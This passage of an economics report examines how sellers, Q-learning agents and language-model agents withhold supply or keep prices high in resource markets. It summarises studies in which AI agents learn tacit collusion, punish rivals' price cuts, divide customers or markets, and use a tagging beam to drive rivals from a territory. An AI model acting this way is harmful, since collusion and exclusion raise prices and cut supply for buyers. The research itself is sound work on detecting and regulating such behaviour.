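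He argues more broadly that market power matters less for exhaustible resources than for ordinary goods. A monopolist of an ordinary good sells less in total, but the owner of an oil field eventually sells everything and can gain only by changing when it sells. In the example with 80 units, this raises revenue by just 1.3 per cent.

Tullock objected in *Monopoly and the rate of extraction of exhaustible resources*, a reply to Stiglitz, that it is quite unrealistic to assume that whatever is not consumed in the first period will be consumed in the second. Without that assumption, the owner in the 120-unit case can leave part of the stock unused for good, which raises its gain to 5.5 per cent and increases society's loss about thirtyfold. Stiglitz's result is a reason to expect little harm from a patient owner with a long future ahead of it, but a much weaker one when the resource may soon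 lose its value.

### Conservation or restriction

Patience can also slow extraction. A price taker that valued next period's money as highly as today's would sell 40 of its 80 units in each period, which is slower than the sole owner's 41.1 and 38.9. A sole owner that gave the second period no weight would sell 50 units at once, more than the competitive 46.7. An outsider who compared only these two sellers' first-period output would wrongly suspect the price taker of withholding supply.

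A learning agent's developer chooses its discount factor, which is the weight the agent places on later rewards, and this may not match the interest rate the agent's owner faces. An auditor has to know the discount factor before attributing slow extraction to market power. The auditor can then compare the agent with a price taker that has the same discount factor.

Slower extraction also benefits later buyers. When a sole owner holds the 80 units, buyers in the first period pay 58.9 instead of the competitive price of 53.3, but buyers in the second pay 61.1 instead of 66.7. Stiglitz still counts the monopoly as inefficient, because first-period buyers could compensate second-period buyers for the faster competitive extraction and still be better off.

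That verdict leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell. Suppose the resource is a fuel, and burning each unit does a fixed amount of damage to others. In the 120-unit case, the sole owner's plan would be better for society than the competitive one if the damage exceeded about 44 per unit, because the reduction in pollution would outweigh the loss from withholding. The owner would still be withholding for its own benefit.

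### Fish that grow back

Restraint is more clearly useful when the stock renews itself. For example, a lake might hold at most 100 tons of fish, with whatever remains at the end of each month doubling, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, five fishers can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons a year, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. If they take everything in the first month, they each get 20 tons and nothing afterwards.

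Each fisher is still tempted to take more. If one takes 20 tons while the others take 10, only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group has to cut next month's catch from 50 tons to 30, so each fisher loses 4 tons if they share the cut equally. The greedy fisher gains 10 tons and loses 4, while the group gains 10 and loses 20. A sole owner of the lake would bear the entire loss, and so wouldn't take the extra fish.

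This restraint increases the amount of fish that reaches buyers over the year, whereas withholding reduces it. An observer can tell the two apart by looking at the stock. Suppose a sole owner sells the fish at a price of 60 minus the tons sold each month, and fishing costs nothing. It earns 500 a month by selling 50 tons and 900 by selling 30. If it sells 30, the 70 tons left in the lake can't grow beyond 100, so leaving the extra 20 tons each month produces no additional fish. Conservation is a reason not to take more than 50 tons, but the owner stops at 30 only because selling less raises the price.

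### Agents that learned to guard a territory

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) tested learning agents on a renewable stock of apples scattered over a map. Apples regrew faster where more apples remained nearby, and not at all where none did. Each agent learned by DQN, and its reward was the number of apples it collected. Agents could also fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps.

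An agent that trained alone learned to harvest efficiently without destroying the stock of apples. Groups did much worse at first. Early in training, the agents moved at random and plenty of apples survived. After about 900 rounds, they had become good at finding apples and stripped the map so quickly that they collected less than half as many per round as when they had moved at random.

Harvests began to recover after about 1,500 rounds because the agents had learned to use the beam to keep rivals away from scarce apples. Some agents were always out of the game, so fewer were harvesting at any moment and the stock survived, even though the agents had not learned to hold back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the round ended.

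In another version, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to drive the others out of one part of the map, kept that territory well stocked and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples elsewhere. Harvests were more unequal on maps with walled areas that were easy to defend, and on one of these maps the first agent to learn to exclude others kept its advantage permanently.

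The agent with the territory wasn't withholding supply, because the apples had no price and it could gain only by collecting more of them. By excluding the others, it protected a stock that they would have destroyed. But exclusion also gives a shared resource a single owner. If the apples had sold at a price that fell as the total harvest grew, the agent would have had a second reason to drive rivals away and, once they were gone, a reason to leave some of its own apples unpicked.

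### Language models at the lake

The lake with five fishers comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Each fisher is a copy of a language model that privately decides how much to catch, sees what the others took, and then discusses it with them. The simulation lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

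Only five of the 13 models in the main comparison ever kept a resource going for all 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs. Several of the other eight used up the whole stock in the first month of every run. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how a new model would behave.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. The models did better with a prompt that asked them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which includes how much the group can take before the stock shrinks. Much of the overfishing was therefore a planning mistake, and a better planner might avoid it without caring any more about the other fishers.

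Discussion, most of it negotiation, also helped, reducing overuse by 21 per cent. At the lake, an agreement to catch 10 tons each preserves the fish. If sellers whose stock was in no danger made a similar agreement to limit supply, they would be forming a cartel.

Later experiments changed the social arrangements. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed the discussion and the hint about everybody acting alike, and told each agent to maximize its long-run harvest. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the relationships between agents in groups of three and five. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent may seize everything left in the pool.

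GovSim rewards agents for the quantity they harvest, and the first two of these successors keep its measure of total gain. Catching less therefore never makes the remaining fish more valuable, so an agent can benefit from restraint only through regrowth. A model that fishes sustainably in GovSim might still withhold fish in a market, and a model that empties the lake might stop sooner if large catches lowered the price. Researchers could test this by running the same simulation once with a fixed price and once with a price that falls as the catch rises. If the agents caught less than 50 tons from a full lake only in the second version, they would be withholding.

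### Learners that sell a finite resource

Very little research places a trial-and-error learner in a market like Hotelling's, with a limited stock and a price that reacts to its sales. The closest work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Nash Equilibria in Non-Renewable Resource Differential Games*, covers markets with one, two and more sellers. It uses reinforcement learning to calculate equilibria and evaluates the method's accuracy and speed. With three or four sellers, the method took much less computing time than a conventional one. This suggests that a learner can handle the problem when a researcher sets it up for that purpose, but not that an ordinary selling agent would learn to withhold supply in a noisy market.

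In *A global asymmetric duopoly game of relatively scarce resources*, Minooei Fard, Di Bartolomeo and Semmler (2026) model competition in rare earths between China and the rest of the world. They compare their method to reinforcement learning, but the two players in the model plan a limited number of steps ahead using known equations, so neither has to experiment to learn how its output affects the price.

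Radovic, Kruitwagen and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Robust Oil and Gas Company Macro-Strategies using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by trial and error to run oil companies in a 30-year business simulation. The reward depended on dividends paid to shareholders. The most successful companies extracted their reserves quickly instead of holding them back, and by the end oil made up about 17 per cent of their assets and gas about 3 per cent. They used the income to buy low-carbon businesses, so they had a strong reason to extract quickly regardless of how their sales affected the oil price. The study looked for profitable business strategies and didn't compare each company's output with what a price taker would have produced.

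People don't follow Hotelling's rule reliably either. *Nonrenewable Resources, Strategic Behavior and the Hotelling Rule* reports a laboratory experiment with two competing producers. Participants with large stocks thought less about the future and extracted too much too early. A learning agent with a large stock might make the same mistake, since selling too much now reduces its revenue only later, when the stock runs low.

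In the two-period example, switching from the competitive plan to the best one gains about four times as much with 120 units as with 80, and noisy prices are less likely to hide the larger gain. This suggests that an agent is more likely to learn to abandon part of a large stock than to slow the extraction of a small one. It would probably have to learn this in simulation, because a real deposit can be extracted only once.

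## Joint restriction among several learning agents

A sole owner can leave part of a resource in the ground without anyone's cooperation. Two competing sellers find it harder to keep output below the Cournot equilibrium, because each could earn more by selling more if the other holds back. In the running example, each produces 26.7 units in equilibrium, and both would earn more if each produced 20.

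Agents that learn separately can end up producing less than the equilibrium output. They may learn to punish any increase in output enough to make it unprofitable, or they may never discover that producing more would be profitable. Output, price and profit can look the same in both cases, but better learning methods may affect the two cases very differently.

### One cycle of punishment

Suppose each seller makes 20 units per period, unless one of them broke the rule in the period before. In that case, each makes 30 for one period and then goes back to 20. Seller A tries to profit by making 30 when the rule calls for 20.

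| Period | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 (A expands) | 30 | 20 | 50 | 900 | 600 |
| 3 (punishment) | 30 | 30 | 40 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 800 | 800 |

Seller A gains 100 in period 2 and loses 200 in period 3. Expansion is therefore unprofitable if A gives next period's profit more than half the weight of current profit.

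The punishment also hurts B, who could earn 625 in period 3 by making 25 units instead of 30. But that would break the rule again and bring another period of punishment, so B would gain 25 in period 3 and lose 200 in period 4.

To learn such a rule, an agent has to remember something about the previous period, or it can't tell when to punish, and it has to give weight to future profit, or the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. If agents that lack either of these keep output low, punishment can't be the reason.

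### Low output without memory

Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found low output in simulations of two to six Q-learners. The agents chose quantities in a market where the price was 40 minus total output and each unit cost 4. Each run lasted a million periods, and the agents experimented less over time. Some had no memory, while others remembered the previous period's quantities and valued next period's profit at 90 per cent of the current period's.

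| Sellers | Joint optimum | Cournot equilibrium | Learners without memory | Learners with memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 18 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 18 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 21.9 |

*Average total output over 100 runs, with a step size of 0.5.*

Every group in the table ended with output between the joint optimum and the equilibrium. Memory and foresight lowered output in some groups and raised it in others, so the threat of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason for the restriction. Output was also further below the equilibrium with six sellers than with two. By contrast, Waltman and Kaymak note that in laboratory experiments with people, output usually ends up close to the equilibrium when there are more than two firms.

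To explain the result, Waltman and Kaymak analysed two sellers without memory who choose between the equilibrium quantity and one smaller quantity. If the smaller quantity is 22, a seller in the running example earns the following profits.

| | Rival makes 22 | Rival makes 26.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes 22 | 792 | 689 |
| Seller makes 26.7 | 836 | 711 |

Making 26.7 is better whatever the rival does. But a Q-learner relies only on its own estimates, and it updates the estimate for a quantity only when it tries that quantity. Suppose both sellers are making 22. Each estimates that 22 earns 792 and that 26.7 earns about 711, because that is what 26.7 earned when the rival was also making it. The second estimate is out of date, since making 26.7 while the rival makes 22 would earn 836.

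These agents experiment by a rule called softmax, or Boltzmann, exploration. The probability of choosing a quantity is proportional to

exp(estimated profit / β),

where a smaller β means less experimentation. An agent therefore rarely tries a quantity that looks much worse than its favourite. When both sellers make 22, the alternative looks worse by 81. When both make 26.7, it looks worse by only about 22.

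To move from high output to low, both sellers have to try 22 in the same period, which raises each one's estimate for 22. To leave low output, one seller has to try 26.7. With β at 10, they try 22 together about once in 100 periods, while at least one of them tries 26.7 about once in 1,600. As β shrinks towards zero, the sellers spend almost all their time at low output. In this example the argument holds only for step sizes above about 0.21, because with smaller steps one joint trial doesn't raise the estimates enough. This fits the simulations, in which a step size of 0.05 left output closer to the equilibrium.

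The result reverses if agents experiment at a fixed rate, however bad the alternative looks. If each has a 1 per cent chance of trying the other quantity, two agents producing 26.7 both try 22 about once in 10,000 periods, while two agents producing 22 see at least one of them try 26.7 about once in 50. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that agents without memory who experiment this way spend almost all their time at the equilibrium in the long run, provided that experiments are rare enough. Getting there can take a very long time, as the paper's subtitle, "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", suggests. The paper concludes that high prices in such simulations come from insufficient learning.

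Agents that stop experimenting altogether can settle permanently on a high price because none of them ever tried to undercut the others. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) calculate a minimum probability that this happens with Q-learners. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance events early in training can decide which of the two prices lasts.

### The forced price cut

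Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for evidence of punishment. Their two Q-learners sold similar products and set prices instead of quantities. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. If both sellers charged the price that maximizes their joint profit, each would sell about 23 per cent less than in the competitive equilibrium and earn 51 per cent more.

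On average, the agents captured 70 to 90 per cent of that extra profit. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its price too, and both prices typically returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The rival's response made the original cut unprofitable, and the researchers interpret that response as punishment. Substantial collusion remained with three or four sellers.

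They doubt that Waltman and Kaymak's agents colluded, because the ones without memory or foresight also restricted output. In this report's terms, the agents in both studies restricted output jointly, but many economists reserve "collusion" for cases where the threat of punishment keeps the price high.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that the forced price cut demonstrates punishment. They studied the same algorithm with only two possible prices, which let them examine every strategy it could learn. The agents didn't reliably learn strategies of reward and punishment, and many of the high prices they settled on rested on no such strategy. Strategies that weren't collusive could also produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut.

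Their other main objection is that learning takes far too long. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle. Those agents were supposed to maximize discounted profit, with each period worth 95 per cent of the one before, so profit 100 periods ahead counts only 0.6 per cent as much as profit today. An owner with those priorities would hardly care what the agents did after period 400,000. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm. The critics think somebody could build an effective colluding algorithm, but they don't think this one is effective.

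### Replies to the critics

In *Algorithmic collusion*, a reply to the wider criticism, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguish "genuine" collusion, which is backed by punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which agents overlook a chance to earn more. They tested Q-learners in a market where each unit cost 1 and buyers would pay up to 2.

Some agents began with estimates that were far too high for every price. Such an agent tries one price after another, because each result falls short of its estimate, until its estimates are realistic. These agents settled on high prices even without memory, so the collusion was spurious. Other agents experimented at random and began with neutral estimates. Without memory, they settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With memory and enough patience, they earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit and punished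 forced price cuts.

This is good evidence that memory and patience matter, because the randomly experimenting agents competed when they lacked either. It doesn't settle the dispute over what the agents' response to a forced price cut means. Calvano and colleagues discuss Epivent and Lambin's finding that the 2020 agents also punished price *increases*, which they regard as puzzling but compatible with genuine collusion.

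They suggest that Waltman and Kaymak's agents kept output low because they stopped experimenting too soon. That may explain the simulations, but in the two-quantity proof the agents run forever and output is still low. How those agents choose their experiments matters, as well as how many they do.

Newer methods shorten the learning time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural networks that update their estimates for many prices at once. Pairs of agents could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if they change prices hourly. At the same pace, 400,000 periods would take more than 45 years.

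In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, the punishments the agents had learned made a one-period price change unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could typically raise its profit by only hundredths of a per cent with such a change.

Frick compares this timescale with a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but didn't change significantly when a station adopted it alone. This suggests that the programs affected one another, but Calvano and colleagues point out that such studies typically can't identify what keeps prices high.

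### Quantities and what the agents observe

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023), a theoretical study of agents that choose quantities, finds that whether they learn to restrict output together can depend on what they observe. It models two actor-critic learners, which estimate long-run profit and adjust a separate policy towards actions with higher estimated profit. The price is either high or low, and a low price becomes more likely as total output rises.

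If the agents observe only the previous price, they can learn to produce the Cournot quantities under standard conditions. Possnig then has them observe instead which of two phases the market is in. A high price keeps the market in its current phase, and a low price moves it to the other.

With this signal, the agents can learn to produce less than the Cournot quantity in phase A and more in phase B. In phase A, an agent that raises output makes a low price more likely and risks moving the market into the unprofitable phase B. In phase B, an agent that cuts output makes a high price more likely, which would keep the market in that phase. Each agent therefore has a reason to stick to its quantity in both phases.

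Under certain conditions on demand and costs, Possnig proves that such agents never settle at the Cournot equilibrium and have a positive probability of learning the two-phase pattern. In a simulation, agents that started near the Cournot equilibrium moved towards the pattern. A designer could therefore make joint restriction more likely by choosing the agents' inputs, without telling them to collude. But the proof relies on a quite specific signal, and the theory doesn't establish that ordinary market data would work the same way.

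Because the price is partly random, the market sometimes enters phase B even when no seller has expanded output. A regulator who measured output during that phase would find more than the Cournot quantity and might conclude that the sellers were competing hard.

### Batteries and the incentive to experiment

Abada and Lambin (2020) tested independent learning programs that bought, stored and sold electricity with batteries. The programs were instructed only to maximize profit, and they knew only past market prices and their own profits. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that this could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, and that a regulator might prevent it by intervening while the programs learn.

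If poor exploration keeps output low, an owner might gain by making its own program explore more. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) studies two owners who each choose a fixed exploration rate for a Q-learner without memory. A program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can exploit its rival until the rival learns this too.

This temptation weakens spurious collusion but doesn't remove it. Conjeaud proves that whenever each owner's chosen rate of experimentation is a best response to the other's, both earn more than in the competitive equilibrium. An owner who sets the rate too high causes the rival's program to compete, and loses the shared profit. The proof assumes that owners can choose only this rate, but a real owner could replace the whole learning method.

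### Learners that return to the Cournot equilibrium

Some simple methods reliably bring sellers back to the Cournot equilibrium. Computer scientists often judge a learning method by its regret, which is how much more the best fixed choice would have earned over the same period if everyone else's choices had stayed the same.

Suppose two sellers each make 20 units a day for 100 days and earn 80,000 each. Either seller could have earned 90,000 by making 30 units a day, the best fixed quantity against a rival making 20. Each seller's regret is therefore 10,000, or 100 a day. If both had made 26.7 units a day, neither could have earned more with another fixed quantity, so regret would be zero.

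A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per period shrinks towards zero over time. Two such learners can't keep making 20 units each, because their regret would stay at 100 a day. In *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, Shi and Zhang (2019) show that the quantities no-regret learners choose converge to the unique Cournot equilibrium in the markets they study. They analyse both agents that observe only the result of their own choice and agents that also learn which direction of change would raise profit. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (2020) proves a similar result for agents that adjust their average output in the direction that raises profit. Under its assumptions, these agents approach the equilibrium exponentially fast.

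These results show that learning agents don't inevitably restrict output jointly. But regret is calculated as if rivals would not retaliate. Under the punishment rule described earlier, a seller that keeps producing 20 has a regret of 100 per period, even though expanding would have triggered punishment and lowered its profit. A no-regret learner gives up the restriction anyway. The convergence proofs therefore depend partly on learners ignoring how rivals will react, and a more far-sighted seller might behave differently.

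A rival may also exploit a no-regret learner. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) warns that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that is manipulating the market from one that prices naively, and that both can keep prices above the competitive level. When sellers choose quantities instead of prices, manipulation can raise total output. In the running example, a seller that commits to making 40 units leads a no-regret rival to settle on 20. The seller that commits earns 800 instead of 711, and total output rises from 53.3 to 60.

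Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach the opposite conclusion for agents that do consider how rivals react. Each agent chooses a nearly best response to what it believes its rivals' strategies are, then checks that belief against what they do. It replaces the belief if it fails the check. If the belief passes, the agent still occasionally tries a new one, but less often when it expects higher profits.

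The agent with the lowest expected profit is the most likely to upset an arrangement. If both agents use the same rule for experimenting, the arrangements that last are those that maximize the lowest earner's expected profit. Wang and Wu prove that in repeated Cournot competition, every seller then earns more than in the one-period equilibrium if, among other conditions, sellers have enough patience, a long enough memory and sufficiently accurate information about what rivals do. Identical sellers can get arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit.

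Each agent is already close to its best long-run response to the others, so it has little to gain by changing its own strategy. A better optimizer therefore wouldn't necessarily restore competition. However, the proof covers a particular learning procedure, and commercial software may not experiment in the same way.

### Dividing customers instead of sharing them

Sellers can also restrict supply by staying out of each other's markets. Suppose two identical towns each have the demand curve of the running example, and the same two sellers can serve both. If they compete in both towns, each seller sells 26.7 units per town and earns 1,422 across the two. If each takes one town and sells 40 units there, each earns 1,600. Total sales across the towns fall from 106.7 units to 80.

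Each seller could still gain by entering the other's town. Selling 20 units there would earn it another 400 if the other seller kept making 40. The division therefore lasts only if there is a threat of retaliation or the sellers haven't learned that entry is profitable. If a regulator looked at only one town, the seller there would look like an ordinary monopolist restricting output alone.

Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, found that Q-learners can divide customers in a similar way. Customers arrived one at a time, and two agents set prices using labels that sorted the customers into segments. In the main simulations, the agents didn't observe each other's past prices. When both used the same labels, each agent came to dominate some segments at high prices, while the two competed intensely in the rest. The agents were more likely to divide up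 the segments whose customers would pay the most.

The agents could coordinate without remembering past prices because Q-learning links the segments. An agent's estimate for one segment includes its best estimate for the next customer's segment, so success in one segment affects its prices in another.

Finer segments reduced collusion overall. About three quarters of the reduction came from having more segments, and the rest from knowing more precisely what customers would pay. Average prices across all customers could hide monopoly prices in some segments, since fierce competition in others would offset them.

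The simulated consumer-goods firms that split into cheap and expensive sellers may have divided their market too. To find out whether they were restricting supply jointly, a researcher would have to check whether an expensive seller could have earned more by expanding, and how its rivals would have responded.

### When a better learner sells more, and when it sells less

Den Boer and colleagues cite two lines of research in which more capable learners compete harder. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave Q-learners enough information to estimate what they would have earned from prices they didn't try, and they priced competitively instead of staying at high prices. Calvano and colleagues add that genuine collusion still emerged where punishment was feasible, even with this improvement.

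Better learning can therefore remove a restriction that exists only because agents have missed a chance to earn more. When two sellers without memory are each stuck at 22 units, total output is 44 and the price is 56. If they learn their best responses, total output rises to 53.3 and the price falls to 46.7. Further learning won't raise output to the competitive level of 80.

When there is only one seller, better learning hurts buyers. A monopolist that has learned poorly might make 60 units and sell them at a price of 40 each, whereas a better learner would cut output to 40 units and charge 60.

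## Language models that choose how much to produce

A seller built on a language model can skip much of the trial and error that Q-learners need. In the experiments described here, with one exception noted below, nobody trains the model on the market it sells in. Each period, a program sends it an instruction to maximize profit, a table of past results, and usually notes the model wrote for itself earlier. The model replies with a quantity or a price. Its parameters don't change during the run, so anything it learns about the market must be in that text.

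A language model starts with knowledge of textbook economics, which a Q-learner lacks. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) notes another difference: a standard learner such as a Q-learner adjusts its choices only from the profits they bring, while a language model can also put a guess about its rivals into words and act on it.

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), ten simulated households sold spare solar power to ten others. When GPT-5-mini ran the sellers and buyers, they traded large volumes from the first round, while agents using a simple trial-and-error method took about 40 rounds to reach similar volumes. The price between the GPT-5-mini agents then climbed from about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to 18, past the equilibrium of 15, because buyers would otherwise have paid the grid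 20. The amount traded stayed high throughout, so the sellers raised the price without withholding supply.

### Two GPT-4 agents

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) have language models directly choose how many units each firm makes and how much it invests in cutting its production cost. With two firms, the price is in effect 300 divided by total output. In equilibrium, each firm makes 150 units at a cost of 0.5 each, sells them for 1 each, and earns 60 after subtracting its investment of 15.

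Buyers in this market spend a total of 300 no matter how much the firms produce. Two firms acting together would increase their profit with every cut in output, almost down to zero, because each cut lowers production costs without reducing revenue. A firm rewarded for revenue would have no reason to withhold supply, since it could always win a larger share of the 300 by producing more. The experiment is therefore about agents that maximize profit.

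Each agent's prompt included instructions to maximize profit and explore widely. It also included the agent's previous output and the market price, both at their equilibrium values, but not the demand formula or any information about who the rival was.

GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium output and investment in all three runs against a rival that always made 150 units, and in all three against a program that made its best response to the previous period's output. The prompt had already supplied the right answer, so these results show that GPT-4 could return to the equilibrium after experimenting, which is easier than finding it from scratch.

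Two GPT-4 agents facing each other behaved differently. In nine runs of 300 periods, they kept investing at least 80 per cent of the equilibrium amount, but output fell in some cases to half the equilibrium level. Average prices over the last 50 periods ranged from 110 per cent to over 180 per cent of the equilibrium price. Given the demand curve, total output was therefore between 9 and about 44 per cent below equilibrium.

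### Did they mean to?

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents deliberately limited production. The agents had found the equilibrium against other rivals, and they invested almost optimally while producing far too little. Two sellers making best responses would have returned to equilibrium in about three steps from every position the agents reached.

Two details of the setup weaken this argument. First, investing the maximum was always the best choice, and the prompt stated the maximum. Second, the best-responding sellers in the calculation use the true demand and cost formulas, which GPT-4 never saw.

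Firms also lost little profit by choosing the wrong output. If one firm cuts from 150 units to 140 while its rival stays at 150, it loses only about 0.3 per cent of its profit. If both cut to 140, each gains about 8 per cent. Two agents experimenting at the same time could both gradually reduce output without planning to, much as Q-learners without memory can.

When each firm produces 75 units, a firm has more to gain by expanding. Each earns 97.5, and one that raised its output to 137 alone would earn about 110. Deshpande and Jacobson did not force one agent to expand to see how the other would respond, so their results don't show whether agents stayed at 75 to avoid retaliation or because they had not found the more profitable output.

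The experiments took place between August 2024 and March 2025, with three to nine runs of each main setting. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. There is also no clear trend to extrapolate, because its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o reached the equilibrium less reliably.

### Large firms hold back and a small one expands

Deshpande and Jacobson also tested GPT-4 with five firms whose equilibrium market shares were 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent. In all three runs, the four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium output and the smallest produced more. Average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above equilibrium. Every firm earned at least its equilibrium profit, and the smallest earned more than twice its equilibrium profit.

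The smallest firm didn't need a subtle strategy to do this, because its best response rises from 50 units to about 118 if the four larger firms cut their combined output from 950 units to 800. But the largest firm produced less than 350 units, even though its best response rises from 350 to about 370 if its rivals cut their output from 650 to 550. The larger firms were therefore restricting output jointly, whether or not they intended to.

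Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firm, or the two largest, with programs that always made a best response.

| Market | Runs | Average price, as a share of the equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, both GPT-4 | 9 | 110% to over 180% |
| Five firms, all GPT-4 | 3 | 112% to 132% |
| Five firms, largest makes best responses | 3 | Lower, but still above 100% |
| Five firms, two largest make best responses | 3 | Close to 100% |
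| Six firms, all GPT-4 | 3 | Up to 115% |
| Six firms, largest makes best responses | 2 | Up to 105% |
| Six firms, two largest make best responses | 2 | Close to 100% |

Part of this effect is mechanical, because the two largest of the five firms make 60 per cent of the output in equilibrium. But the firms still run by GPT-4 also moved closer to their equilibrium quantities, and the smallest stopped producing far more than its own.

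The replacement programs calculated their choices from the exact demand and cost formulas, which a regulator would rarely have. Deshpande and Jacobson acknowledge that enforcing best responses in a real market could be difficult. The remedy also doesn't stop each firm from restricting output on its own. In the two-firm market, firms with the same costs that took the price as given would make 600 units, twice the equilibrium total.

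### One product each

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave two firms a choice between two products. Each product's price is 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main version, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The firms can compete in both products, or each can keep to the one it makes more cheaply.

| | Cournot equilibrium | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
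|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumer surplus per product | 1,344 | 900 |

When the firms divide the market, consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, falls by 444 per product. Society as a whole loses only 89, because the cheaper producer now makes every unit, which lowers production costs. If the firms had equal costs, there would be no such saving.

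In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm ended up with one product to itself. Consumer surplus was about 73 per cent of the equilibrium level, close to the 67 per cent that complete division would produce. The agents also divided the market when their costs differed by only 1.

Each firm kept to its own market, though either could have gained up to 200 a round for a time by entering the other's. Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a product they had dropped, and conclude that the agents understood that returning would provoke retaliation.

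A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. The agents were told that producing very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if this raised profit, and that maximizing each round's profit was a way to maximize the long-run total. An agent that followed the first hint and then stopped experimenting would stay out of the market even if it expected no retaliation for entering.

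Lin and colleagues tested six models, always in matching pairs. Many divided the markets, but only a few limited production enough to hurt buyers, so evidence that models divided a market does not by itself show that they withheld supply.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played a similar game. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so using different companies' models didn't reliably protect buyers.

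### When the sellers differ

In most other recent experiments, the agents set prices. A higher price usually means fewer sales, but an agent that chooses a price may respond to its rivals differently from one that chooses a quantity. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about how agents choose how much to produce.

Keppo and colleagues found that whether agents charged high prices depended heavily on their instructions and information. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents told to maximize profit over a long horizon charged 22 per cent more than the competitive equilibrium price, while two agents told to consider only the present charged about the equilibrium price.

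| Sellers | Price above competitive equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so a difference in ability didn't restore competition. The steep fall between three and five sellers contrasts with Deshpande and Jacobson's results, where prices stayed above equilibrium with five and six firms. The experiments differ in the model, the demand curve and what the agents choose, so the number of firms alone may not explain the contrast.

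Lee tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model, all inexpensive models with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Lee ran each mix of models 20 times, with four sellers setting prices for 200 periods in each run. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers earned on average 79 per cent of the extra profit available from full collusion, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano sellers earned none of it because they usually charged more than a monopolist would.

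Some agents restricted sales so much that they reduced their own profits. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, every agent's opening price. Lee's demand formula implies that only about 7 per cent of potential customers buy at that price, compared with 76 per cent at the monopoly price of 2.05 and 98 per cent in equilibrium. Each seller earned less than half its equilibrium profit, so an observer who looked only at profits could mistake these runs for fierce competition.

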